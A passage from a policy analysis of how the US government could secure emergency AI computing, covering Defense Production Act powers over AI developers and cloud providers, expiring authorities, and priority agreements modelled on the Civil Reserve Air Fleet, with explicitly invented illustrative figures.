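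- Title I would let the government place rated orders for the chips. Dodge thinks the president would first have to find that chips are scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. (The Act attaches those findings to controlling a material's general distribution, so an ordinary priority order may not need them.)
- The Defense Production Act Fund would pay. Congress put $588 million into it for fiscal 2024.

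Dodge gives a price of up to $30,000 for an H100. At that price, $50 million would buy about 1,670 chips, slightly more than NAIRR's whole stock of that class, and the full $588 million would buy 19,600. The actual numbers would be lower, because the government would also need servers, networking, buildings and power, and the fund has to cover every other shortage the Act deals with.

The plan looks expensive as emergency preparation unless the chips are also used heavily for other work. The 6,400 chips for the weekend attack would cost $192 million to buy, about a hundred times the $1.8 million to rent them for 72 hours. The government would have to buy them well before the crisis, because a data centre cannot be built in three days, even under a priority order. Dodge suggests developing the cloud from NAIRR, which would keep the chips in use and give NAIRR the machines that its operations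 centre cannot buy.

If the government uses rated orders, the plan also requires some compulsion at the start. But this would happen only once, in ordinary times, to obtain a standard product at a known price. A chipmaker would probably accept this more readily than a developer would accept an order to hand over its model.

### The case for owning the machines

Britain and the European Union have also bought AI supercomputers, and ownership offers them a similar advantage. In a crisis, a government that owns a machine can decide which work to stop without having to persuade or compel anyone else to free it up. Scientists still lose time, but the government has more right to interrupt research it is paying for than to interrupt a hospital's cloud contract.

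The comparison with Colossus overstates the problem of scale, at least for a short emergency. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes with four chips each, so a job needing 6,400 chips would take up 1,600 nodes. Running it for 72 hours would use 115,200 node-hours, or 0.6 per cent of the 20 million that the Leadership Computing Challenge can allocate on Frontier in a year. If the job needed 6,400 modern chips, each doing five times as much work as one of Frontier's, it would take 8,000 nodes for three days, which Frontier could just about supply. Public machines are too small to train a frontier model, or to handle an emergency that lasts months and leaves no room for science.

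Ageing hardware is a harder problem. In November 2024, Oak Ridge switched off Summit, which was the world's fastest supercomputer when the consortium formed. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that hardware costs and user numbers are already growing faster than public investment in research computing.

The most serious limit is that the government has no frontier model of its own to run on these machines. Even with 100,000 idle chips, it would need a developer to install a model, adapt it to the hardware and agree on how officials may use it. An agreement to keep a current frontier model installed at one or two national laboratories would therefore improve readiness more than adding a few thousand chips.

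The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is building the closest thing to a public alternative, a set of open models, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Officials could run these models on any machine without asking permission. But the Institute is designing them for scientific research, and responders to the weekend attack would want the model that is best at finding and fixing software flaws.

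## What the Defense Production Act can require of an AI company

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main American law for making a company fill a government order that it would rather refuse. Congress passed it early in the Korean War with factories in mind, and presidents have since used it to speed up supplies such as body armour and vaccines. In September 2026 President Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in threats from AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warned nobody had tested these laws against frontier models.

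The Act clearly lets officials put their orders ahead of an AI company's other customers. The law is unsettled on whether they can also decide what the company sells them and on what terms.

### Seven titles, three of them in force

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) had seven titles, and four have ended.

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | In force |
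| II | Seizure of property | Ended in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Ended in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Ended in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and property credit | Ended in 1952 and 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information-gathering and general provisions | In force |

Under Title III, which Dodge wanted to use to buy chips, the government pays companies. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Title VII lets officials collect information from industry. It also provides for voluntary agreements between competing companies and for a reserve of executives who can join the government in a crisis.

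The power to compel a sale is in Title I, and nearly all of it is in one section.

### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Section 101, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lists as 50 U.S.C. 4511, gives the president three powers:

- The priority power lets the president require a supplier to perform certain contracts or orders before all others. They must be ones the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".
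- To secure that priority, the president can require anyone capable of filling such an order to accept it.
- The allocation power lets the president direct who gets materials, services and facilities, in what amounts, and "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate.

Congress exempted employment contracts from the government's power to make companies accept contracts and give them priority. An official therefore cannot use a rated order to conscript an engineer, though the engineer's employer might have to supply a support service it already sells.

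"National defense" covers more than the armed forces. The Act's statement of purpose mentions natural and man-made disasters, terrorism and the restoration of critical infrastructure, so the imagined attack on hospitals and utilities would very probably qualify.

Agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software and IT services, but hardly ever use the allocation power. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, found that it had barely used the power since. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein relies on Baker's work for much of his analysis in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

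Commentators often describe Title I as a power for shortages only. The Congressional Research Service writes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that before using it, the president must find both scarcity and unavoidable disruption to the civilian market, the two findings that Dodge applied to chips.

Under section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act, the president needs a finding of scarcity only to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The history supports this narrow reading, because in 1953 Congress kept priorities and allocations for defence production but ended them for the civilian market except in serious shortages. The president therefore needs no such finding to order some chips from one cloud provider, but would probably need one to tell every provider how to divide its chips among its customers.

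Even an industry-wide order might not need the findings described in section 101(b) if it covered computing time instead of chips. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991, but section 101(b) still refers to controlling a "material", and renting out a chip by the hour looks like a service. However, the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary" to using a product, so a provider could argue that the findings are still required.

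The requirement would not be hard to meet in a real crisis. On 18 March 2020, four days before announcing the supercomputing consortium, President Trump made both findings for ventilators and protective equipment in one sentence of an executive order.

### A rated order for 20,000 chips

Suppose that the attack on hospitals and utilities does not end after a weekend, and the government wants 20,000 AI chips for 30 days. It turns to a cloud provider with 100,000. All the figures in this example are invented:

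- 5,000 chips are spare.
- 10,000 are working on an earlier rated order from the Defense Department.
- 30,000 are training the provider's own AI model.
- 55,000 are on rent to ordinary customers.

The first problem is finding the right official. A 2012 executive order divides the president's Title I powers among departments by type of resource, so the health department covers health supplies and the Energy Department covers energy. Computing would most naturally count as an industrial resource, which the Commerce Department covers. Commerce's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, let it authorise other agencies to rate orders for approved programmes. The Defense Department has this authority for its own contracts, according to supplier guidance from NDIA, a defence industry association.

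A priority order from the Defense Department under the Act must carry a rating of either DO, which outranks all ordinary orders, or DX, which outranks DO orders as well. It must also include an authorised signature, a statement that the supplier must comply, and a specific delivery date, which cannot be "immediately".

A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. The weekend attack would be long over before the provider had to reply. If the order states that it is for emergency preparedness, officials can shorten the deadline to as little as six hours when the hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours when it is imminent. If an official omits that statement by mistake, the provider could take two or three weeks to reply.

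The six-hour deadline applies only to replying to the order. If the provider cannot deliver by the date requested, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot justify a rejection by saying it has promised the chips to ordinary customers.

The rules also let a supplier reject a rated order on several other grounds, of which three matter here:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
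- The order is for an item the supplier does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes or acquires the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold in that period, whichever is greater.

Commerce can override any of these grounds, because they apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The provider in this example would struggle to use them anyway, because it rents out the same kind of chip every day and 20,000 chips is well below the 65,000 it already supplies to others.

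To fill a DO order, the provider can use the 5,000 spare chips but must take another 15,000 from its own training run or its customers, because the new order cannot displace the earlier DO order. Under a DX order, it could also take the Defense Department's other 10,000. Pausing half of the training run would do the least harm. But the rules do not set an order for interrupting ordinary customers, and the provider might prefer to keep training and cut off customers who pay little, some of which could be hospitals. Commerce can prevent this with a directive, which outranks even a DX order, but an official would have to recognize the need in time.

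The government pays the normal price. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that comes to:

20,000 × 24 × 30 × $4 = $57.6 million

The provider may not charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. But the government does not compensate anyone whose work stops. If all 15,000 chips came from customers, those customers would lose computing time worth $43.2 million at the same price. They might get refunds, but a month's interruption could cost them far more.

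They would have trouble recovering the rest from the provider. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody owes damages for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. This clearly covers a claim that the provider broke a contract by putting the government first. Lawyers disagree over whether it would also defeat an injury claim, such as one from a patient harmed by a model's faulty patch.

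Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government would pay $10,000 for seven and a half minutes of this order, so a large company would worry much more about the publicity and its executives being prosecuted than about the fine.

The rules also bar an agency from using a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than it needs it. After 30 days the order is complete, and the provider can return the chips to its own work.

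### Faster service and dedicated capacity

AI companies sell models as well as chips, and a government may want more than priority access to a model. The legal risk rises as the government's demands move further from what the company already sells.

The easiest demand is for faster service. An agency that already uses a developer's hosted model could require the developer to process the agency's requests before anyone else's. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established. The developer's best objection would be that it cannot meet the date or the volume. It could also insist on its regular terms, including its usage policy. The rules forbid suppliers from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable ordinary orders, but they do not entitle the government to better ones.

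Dedicated capacity means servers that only the government uses, or a separate copy of the model on government systems. Cloud providers routinely sell reserved servers, so they have no obvious ground for refusing. A developer that has only offered a shared online service has a stronger case, because it could argue that it does not provide private installations and that the government is asking it to start a new line of business. The government could answer that the allocation power covers "facilities" as well as services.

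The developer's sales history would therefore matter a great deal. After installing o3 at Los Alamos, for example, OpenAI could hardly claim that it never supplies such installations. This is a problem for any developer considering standing access, because agreeing to a new kind of service in ordinary times weakens its legal grounds for refusing the same service later.

### The same model without its usage policy

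A usage policy may forbid customers from using a model for mass surveillance or to control weapons without human involvement. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic over such restrictions.

The government would argue that it wants an existing product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract changes. It could try the priority power, but the developer could reply that the buyer was refusing its regular terms of sale, which is a permitted ground for rejecting an order unless Commerce directs otherwise. The wording of the allocation power suits the government better, because it covers services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate. The government could argue that this lets the president allocate the model on condition that the usage policy does not apply.

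The developer would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. It could add that Congress wrote the allocation power to distribute scarce goods, and that removing a contract's safety terms does not distribute anything.

An AI company could also appeal to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they will accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government has a fair answer to part of this argument, since Congress clearly meant the Act to let presidents direct private industry. But that general authority does not clearly include setting the rules for military AI.

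Rozenshtein quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has a "slam dunk", and thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government. That seems right on the text alone, but a court might be reluctant to approve a new use for a power that officials have hardly used in seventy years.

The legal fight would matter less in the weekend attack. Responders would mostly want a model with fewer restrictions on finding software flaws, which some developers already provide to vetted security teams. An agency could order the service those teams get without changing the rest of the usage policy.

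Removing a contractual rule also does not change a model's training. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, it will still refuse them, and a government that wanted it to comply would have to ask for a different model.

### A retrained model

An order to retrain a model looks much more like an order for a new product. The government's best argument for requiring retraining is that the Act's definition of services in the U.S. Code includes any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. If a frontier model is such an item, retraining it is a service that the president can require.

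The main obstacle is Baker's reading of the Act, which is that companies cannot be made to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that they can. Baker replies that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The Commerce rules partly support Baker, since they let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, but they also let Commerce override that exception. An agency cannot use a regulation to give itself a power that Congress left out of the statute, so if Baker is right, the override does not help the government.

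The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, concluding that the government wanted authority that "Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Congress expressly granted a power to compel in that law. Rozenshtein still expects that courts may balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

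A developer could also argue under the First Amendment that choosing what a model will and won't say is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's, and that forced retraining would make the developer express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices platforms make with algorithms are protected expression, although several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument is probably stronger for what a model will say about politics than for whether it will help steer a drone, which looks more like conduct than speech.

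A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court to block the order temporarily. Courts can sometimes do this within days, but that is slow for a three-day emergency, and the retraining could take even longer.

Baker points out that the possibility of officials using a legal power can be enough to get them what they want through consultation, without an order. Companies face added pressure because they cannot be sure they would win a dispute over usage policies or retraining.

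### Weights and unreleased models

None of the four demands requires a developer to hand over its weights or a model it has not released. Some officials might want the weights so they can run a model independently, and unreleased models so they can use the newest abilities before anyone else.

The Act could plausibly cover model weights, because the U.S. Code defines materials to include products, components and related technical information, and a file of learned numbers could fit any of these. Even if weights count as materials, a developer might not have to sell them. Most frontier developers sell the use of their models and keep the weights, so they could argue that they do not supply weights. Weights also have no regular price, so the rule against overcharging gives little guidance on what the government should pay for a company's most valuable asset.

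A developer could also argue from the Act's history that Title I does not let the government demand a model's weights. Weights give the government such complete control of a model that demanding them is close to taking the property itself. Title II allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power end in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, so it would be odd if Title I still granted it.

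The exception for items a company makes for its own use fits an unreleased model almost exactly, because the developer trained the model, uses it internally and has filled no orders for it. The government would answer by defining the item more broadly. If a developer has sold access to "its most capable model" for years, officials could say the unreleased model is only the latest version of that product. The developer would respond that each model has its own name, price and safety testing, and that it has good reasons for not releasing this one.

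The exception weakens once the developer has an outside customer. If it sells early access to a few banks or security firms, it has begun to fill orders and must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it has sold. A developer that wants to keep the exception therefore has a reason to limit early access, even where that access would help defenders.

### The 2023 reporting rule

The government has applied the Act to AI developers once. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the information-gathering powers in Title VII to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

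President Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about two and a half times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

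Republican critics called the requirement "overreach". Their legal argument was that Congress granted the power to collect information so that officials could check whether industry could supply the nation's defence. Biden's order used it largely to monitor the safety of commercial products, which looked like regulating AI without asking Congress for a law. Defenders could answer that a government needs to know what AI models can do, and who can steal them, to judge whether it can rely on them.

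The case for reports on computing clusters is much stronger than the case for reports on safety tests, where the critics had a point. An official who needs 20,000 chips within hours has to know which companies have them, what type they are and where the chips are located. The Commerce Department could ask for that information alone, which would intrude on developers far less than asking for a list of their models' weaknesses.

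Rozenshtein notes that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But that use does not help the government much with Title I, because requiring a company to answer questions is very different from requiring it to change its product.

### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They lapsed at the end of September 2025, and by February 2026 Congress had renewed them until September 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended them again, and the text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contains a section on the Act. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Phillips reported later that month that the Act would expire in December. The law's funding runs out on 11 December.

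As of 7 December, Congress had not agreed on what would follow. Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders wanted a large package that might include the annual defence policy bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. The next day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed funding the government until 19 March 2027. The Act will lapse again unless the legislation Congress passes also extends it.

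If the Act lapsed, its section on energy supplies would remain in force, and the Commerce rules could still draw on the Selective Service Act, an older law that gives priority to orders for the armed forces. Neither is well suited to helping hospitals and water utilities. Unlike a signed contract, an emergency plan that depends on rated orders can therefore stop working because of an unrelated budget dispute.

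### The bill to confine Title I to emergencies

The most developed proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August.

The bill responds to a complaint that presidents of both parties have stretched the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) writes that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". The bill would allow the president to use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

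How much the new condition would restrict officials depends on where it appears in the Act. The Congressional Research Service reads it as applying to all of Title I, so officials could issue rated orders only during a declared emergency. That would be a major change, because the Defense Department uses rated orders in ordinary procurement. However, the introduced text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) places the condition in section 101(b), alongside the scarcity findings. There, it would limit only control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. An order to one developer would not require a declared emergency, whether or not the order kept the developer's usage policy.

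If the bill's supporters want to confine all of Title I to emergencies, they should move the condition to section 101(a). They would then need an exception for routine defence orders, or the Pentagon would lose a power it uses constantly.

Even the broad version might not restrain a president much. President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and later presidents renewed it. A president responding to the weekend attack could rely on such a declaration instead of making a new one. The condition would do more to prevent orders unrelated to any crisis, such as one meant to win a contract dispute.

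Other changes in the bill could matter as much to AI companies. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president could act only when an order was necessary to promote national defence. A company could then argue that an order was useful but not necessary. The bill would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, extendable by 180 days, and raise the maximum fine to $100,000, which would still buy only 75 minutes of computing at the price in the earlier example.

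One provision would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. If AI counted as a critical technology, agencies might use this power to set aside the grounds on which a developer can now reject a rated order, including the exception that protects unreleased models.

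## Agreements that give governments priority in an emergency

A priority agreement is a contract, signed before an emergency, in which a company promises to serve the government first once one begins. In return, the company gets money, regular business or legal protection. A rated order can also put the government first, but it comes during the emergency, when there is little time to negotiate over data, clearances and the customers who lose service.

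In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated purpose was to prepare the department for a significant conflict. An attack on hospitals and water utilities might also count as a national emergency, but these agreements would not help CISA unless they covered civilian agencies.

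### What followed the Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed out. It is not an executive order and does not itself give the Pentagon priority access, although Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025) reported that it "grants" this access. More than sixteen months later, no signed agreement giving the Pentagon emergency priority over other computing customers appears to be public.

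In the meantime, the Pentagon has arranged ordinary access. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its networks for secret and top secret work (DefenseScoop, 2026). Some of those companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, had worked on classified systems for years, and it was not clear that the new agreements changed much for them (*US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*, San Mateo Daily Journal). In August, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia announced "AI factories" with 100,000 chips for federal customers (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). These deals could make an emergency agreement much easier to carry out, since the software and secure connections would already be in place.

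Congress has done less. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes selected parts of the defence law for fiscal 2026, none of which provides for priority access to computing. The closest provision is for a steering committee on advanced AI, which must work out what resources the defence department will need.

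The House bill for fiscal 2027, which had not become law by early December, contains a section called "Establishment of Civil Reserve Industrial Base", according to the House Armed Services Committee. The name recalls the airline reserve described below, but the section is among the bill's logistics provisions, which suggests it is aimed more at factories and repair shops than at data centres. A new law may not be necessary, because the department can write priority terms into its own contracts. Field (2026) finds in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers worry the department has not used the flexible powers they gave it in recent years.

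The department's fiscal 2027 request for integrated AI infrastructure would likewise buy capacity for everyday use, not pay companies to stand by. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, puts the request at nearly $30 billion.

Two current negotiations would be good places to ask for emergency terms. The Pentagon is preparing a successor to its $9 billion cloud contract and wants to open it to more than the four largest providers (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). The Army is offering land at nine bases to companies that build AI data centres, on the condition that they can power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). The Army could also ask for a share of the chips.

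### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The main working model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines pledge aircraft and crews to the military. It grew out of the Defense Production Act in the early 1950s. The National Science and Technology Council cited it in the 2021 blueprint for a computing reserve.

Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet because membership brings government business. Members routinely carry more than 90 per cent of the military's passengers and 40 per cent of its cargo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). The encyclopaedia entry *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* lists $418 million in guaranteed business for fiscal 2005, and more than $1.5 billion in additional planned business. Military planners and airline dispatchers also get to know each other through this daily work, before a crisis occurs.

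The US military can call up the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilisation. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the Secretary of Defense's approval. Airlines have 24 to 72 hours from receiving a task to have aircraft and crews ready, depending on the stage, according to Air Mobility Command's fact sheet, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

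Its terms give the airlines considerable protection. They keep operational control of their aircraft, which remain civilian, and they have a right of first refusal based on operational risk. The military asks for volunteers first and considers activation only when too few come forward. It also inspects each airline before awarding a contract and reviews the airline's safety and finances every six months.

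According to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, 24 airlines had pledged 553 aircraft as of June 2014. The pledge fell to 450 aircraft from 25 airlines by September 2022 and to 441 from 27 by September 2024, a drop of a fifth in a decade. The fleet still exceeded the military's minimum of 256 "wide-body equivalents," a unit planners use because the aircraft differ so much in size.

The military has activated the fleet three times:

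- **1990–91, Gulf War.** The military called up Stage I in August 1990 and Stage II in January 1991. Airlines complained afterwards that competitors had taken their customers while their aircraft were away, and there were problems over war-risk insurance. The government later tied more of its peacetime travel business to membership.
- **2003, Iraq War.** The military called up only the passenger aircraft in Stage I and relied on volunteers for cargo.
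- **2021, evacuation of Kabul.** The Pentagon requested 18 aircraft from six airlines to move evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan. Commercial airliners flew more than 420 flights in support of the operation, as Federal Times (2023) reported.

(Air & Space Forces Magazine counts the Berlin Airlift as an activation, but that ended before the programme existed.)

The order for the Kabul evacuation came a week after the city fell, so the decision took several times as long as the shortest deadline the airlines had to meet. Transportation Command later wondered whether the programme needed an overhaul, but a 2023 study concluded that it did not.

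The military has not activated it since then. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Transportation Command gave the airlines classified briefings on the dangers and the cargo to be moved, and five companies volunteered. In 2024, five or six of their freighters landed in Poland each day. The same approach worked for supplies to Israel after October 2023. David Atkinson, who manages the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that activation is "something we try to avoid" because it disrupts the airlines' business, and he attributed the programme's success to trust. The power to activate it probably encourages airlines to volunteer, although those with valuable government contracts have other reasons to agree.

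### Ships and telephone calls

Sealift works similarly, but the government also pays a direct retainer. Its Maritime Security Program pays commercial shippers to keep vessels available for wartime, as Breaking Defense (2025) notes. It pays more than $5 million a year for each of about 60 ships, or over $300 million in total. A separate agreement lets the military call on shipping companies' capacity in three stages.

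Priority telephone service is much cheaper because it takes nothing away from other customers until the lines are full. CISA gives emergency officials, hospitals and utilities a code that moves their calls to the front of the queue when networks are congested. A priority call normally waits for the next free line rather than cutting off a conversation in progress.

A hosted AI model could work the same way. The developer would mark certain accounts in advance and process their requests first whenever its servers were busy. Other users would get slower answers. In the first hours of the weekend attack, this might be more useful than a block of reserved chips, because responders could keep using the accounts they already had.

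### Agreements between competitors

A contract between the government and one cloud provider raises no particular antitrust problem. But in the weekend attack, three developers might want to compare spare capacity, divide the victims among themselves and agree whose customers to cut off. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from sharing that kind of information and dividing up customers, even if their motives are good.

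Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies make a voluntary agreement, with more detailed "plans of action" under it, when the president finds a threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. The president can delegate the power to start an agreement only to Senate-confirmed officials. Companies can suggest an agreement but cannot start one themselves.

The sponsoring official has to consult the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and then hold meetings with the companies, normally open to the public, with at least seven days' notice. Before the agreement takes effect, the official must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Both antitrust agencies then monitor the agreement, and the companies keep records for them. It lasts up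 to five years unless the officials renew it.

In return, a company sued under antitrust law can defend itself by showing that it was carrying out the agreement. The defence fails if the company stepped outside the agreement or used it as cover for fixing prices. Section 708 also provides a defence against breach-of-contract claims when action under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. This would matter to a cloud provider whose customers lost access to chips.

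FEMA used section 708 in the pandemic. President Trump delegated the power to the homeland security and health departments on 27 March 2020, FEMA held a public meeting in May, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December. Later plans covered tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases. Hospitals were already short of masks in March, so the agreement came far too late for the first wave.

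Medical distributors got faster help from the Justice Department, which told five of them by letter in early April 2020 that it did not intend to challenge their cooperation. Such a letter is useful, but it does not stop a competitor or customer from suing.

An AI agreement would therefore have to exist before the attack. Unlike most of the Act, section 708 has no expiry date, so it would stay in force through the budget disputes that threaten rated orders. The public meetings are awkward for discussing which data centres could take over from which, though officials can close them to protect secrets. The government would also have to watch for the largest developers using the agreement to set terms that smaller ones could not meet.

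### A three-stage computing reserve

In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, proposes that the military be able to mobilise commercial data centres much as it does airliners. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes a similar "Strategic Compute Reserve" of commercial data centres that the government would certify in peacetime and convert to classified work in a war. Neither proposal sets out stages with numbers and prices, so the figures below are invented to show how such an arrangement might work.

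Three cloud companies own 600,000 AI chips between them and rent them out at $4 per chip per hour, or $35,040 per chip per year. They pledge a quarter of the chips.

| Stage | Emergency | Chips available in total | Deadline | Whose work stops | Added standby payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | An attack on one sector, lasting days | 6,400 | 6 hours | The companies' own training runs | $11 million |
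| II | A national attack, lasting weeks | 40,000 | 24 hours | Also customers who accepted interruption in return for a discount | $118 million |
| III | A war or very long emergency | 150,000 | 72 hours | Also ordinary customers, except hospitals, utilities and emergency services | $77 million |

Stage I is enough for the weekend attack. Because it delays only their own training, the companies ask for just 5 per cent of the chips' rental value to keep 6,400 of them ready:

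6,400 × $35,040 × 0.05 = $11.2 million

Stage II adds 33,600 chips from customers who get 10 per cent off for accepting interruption in a declared emergency, and the government reimburses the cloud companies. Interruptible contracts are familiar because these companies already sell cheap "spot" capacity that they can take back at a few minutes' notice. Stage III adds 110,000 chips from customers who would ordinarily expect uninterrupted service. They get 2 per cent off because activation is so unlikely.

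The government also pays $50 million a year for cleared staff, secure connections, installed models and exercises. The whole reserve then costs about $256 million a year, somewhat less than the retainers for ships. Renting all 150,000 chips and leaving them idle would cost $5.3 billion.

Using the reserve costs extra. At the normal price, 72 hours of Stage I costs $1.8 million, 30 days of Stage II costs $115 million, and 90 days of Stage III costs $1.3 billion. Compensating the customers cut off in Stage III at $2 per chip per hour would add $475 million.

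Even then, some customers would be worse off. The discount would save a start-up that rents 1,000 chips about $700,000 a year, but a 90-day interruption could put it out of business, so it might sensibly move to a provider outside the reserve. Airlines had the same complaint after the Gulf War. The remedy is probably to include every large provider or to pay displaced customers properly.

The contract should name the official who can activate each stage. Each activation should end automatically, perhaps after seven days for Stage I and 30 days for the others, unless the official renews it. The contract should also list the protected customers beforehand, including hospitals that use the model through another company's software.

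Offering ordinary government business instead of a retainer, as the military does with airlines, might not persuade the largest cloud companies to pledge emergency access. Five technology companies, including the four that hold the Pentagon's cloud contract, plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The contract is worth $9 billion over its whole life, about 1.3 per cent of that. Smaller providers have more to gain, which is a good reason to admit them to the next contract and ask for a pledge in exchange.

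### How AI computing differs from aircraft

Any suitable freighter can carry military cargo, whichever airline owns it, although military pallets need strengthened floors and tie-downs that many newly converted freighters lack. AI work is harder to move. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need weeks of adaptation before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's and, as with the Energy Department's supercomputers, scattered chips cannot share one large job. A pledge of "150,000 chips" therefore means little unless the contract specifies their type, their location and the network between them. The contract would also need a unit like the wide-body equivalent, because a chip pledged in 2026 may do only a fraction of the work of one delivered in 2028.

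Security is a larger obstacle for military work. Carroll explains that current rules require classified work to run in dedicated, government-controlled facilities, and that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centres. Carroll suggests using software controls to separate classified work from other work on the same machines, as Google already does for sensitive but unclassified government data. Carroll accepts that these controls are not foolproof. The Special Competitive Studies Project suggests certifying some buildings in advance, which is safer but limits the reserve to those buildings. In the attack on hospitals, most of the data would be private but not classified, so an unclassified reserve could start much sooner.

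Clearance may already matter more than the number of chips. During the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces' daily use of AI peaked at 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites this as evidence of a growing need for computing. It is an increase of more than fortyfold, but still a modest load:

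20,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 231,000 tokens per second

If an eight-chip server can process 5,000 tokens per second (an assumed figure), 47 servers, with 376 chips in total, could handle the average demand. Even if demand were ten times higher, the military would need fewer than 4,000 chips. Retraining models during a war, which is Carroll's main concern, could take many more. But for running models, the campaign is better evidence for certifying commercial servers than for reserving a large number of them.

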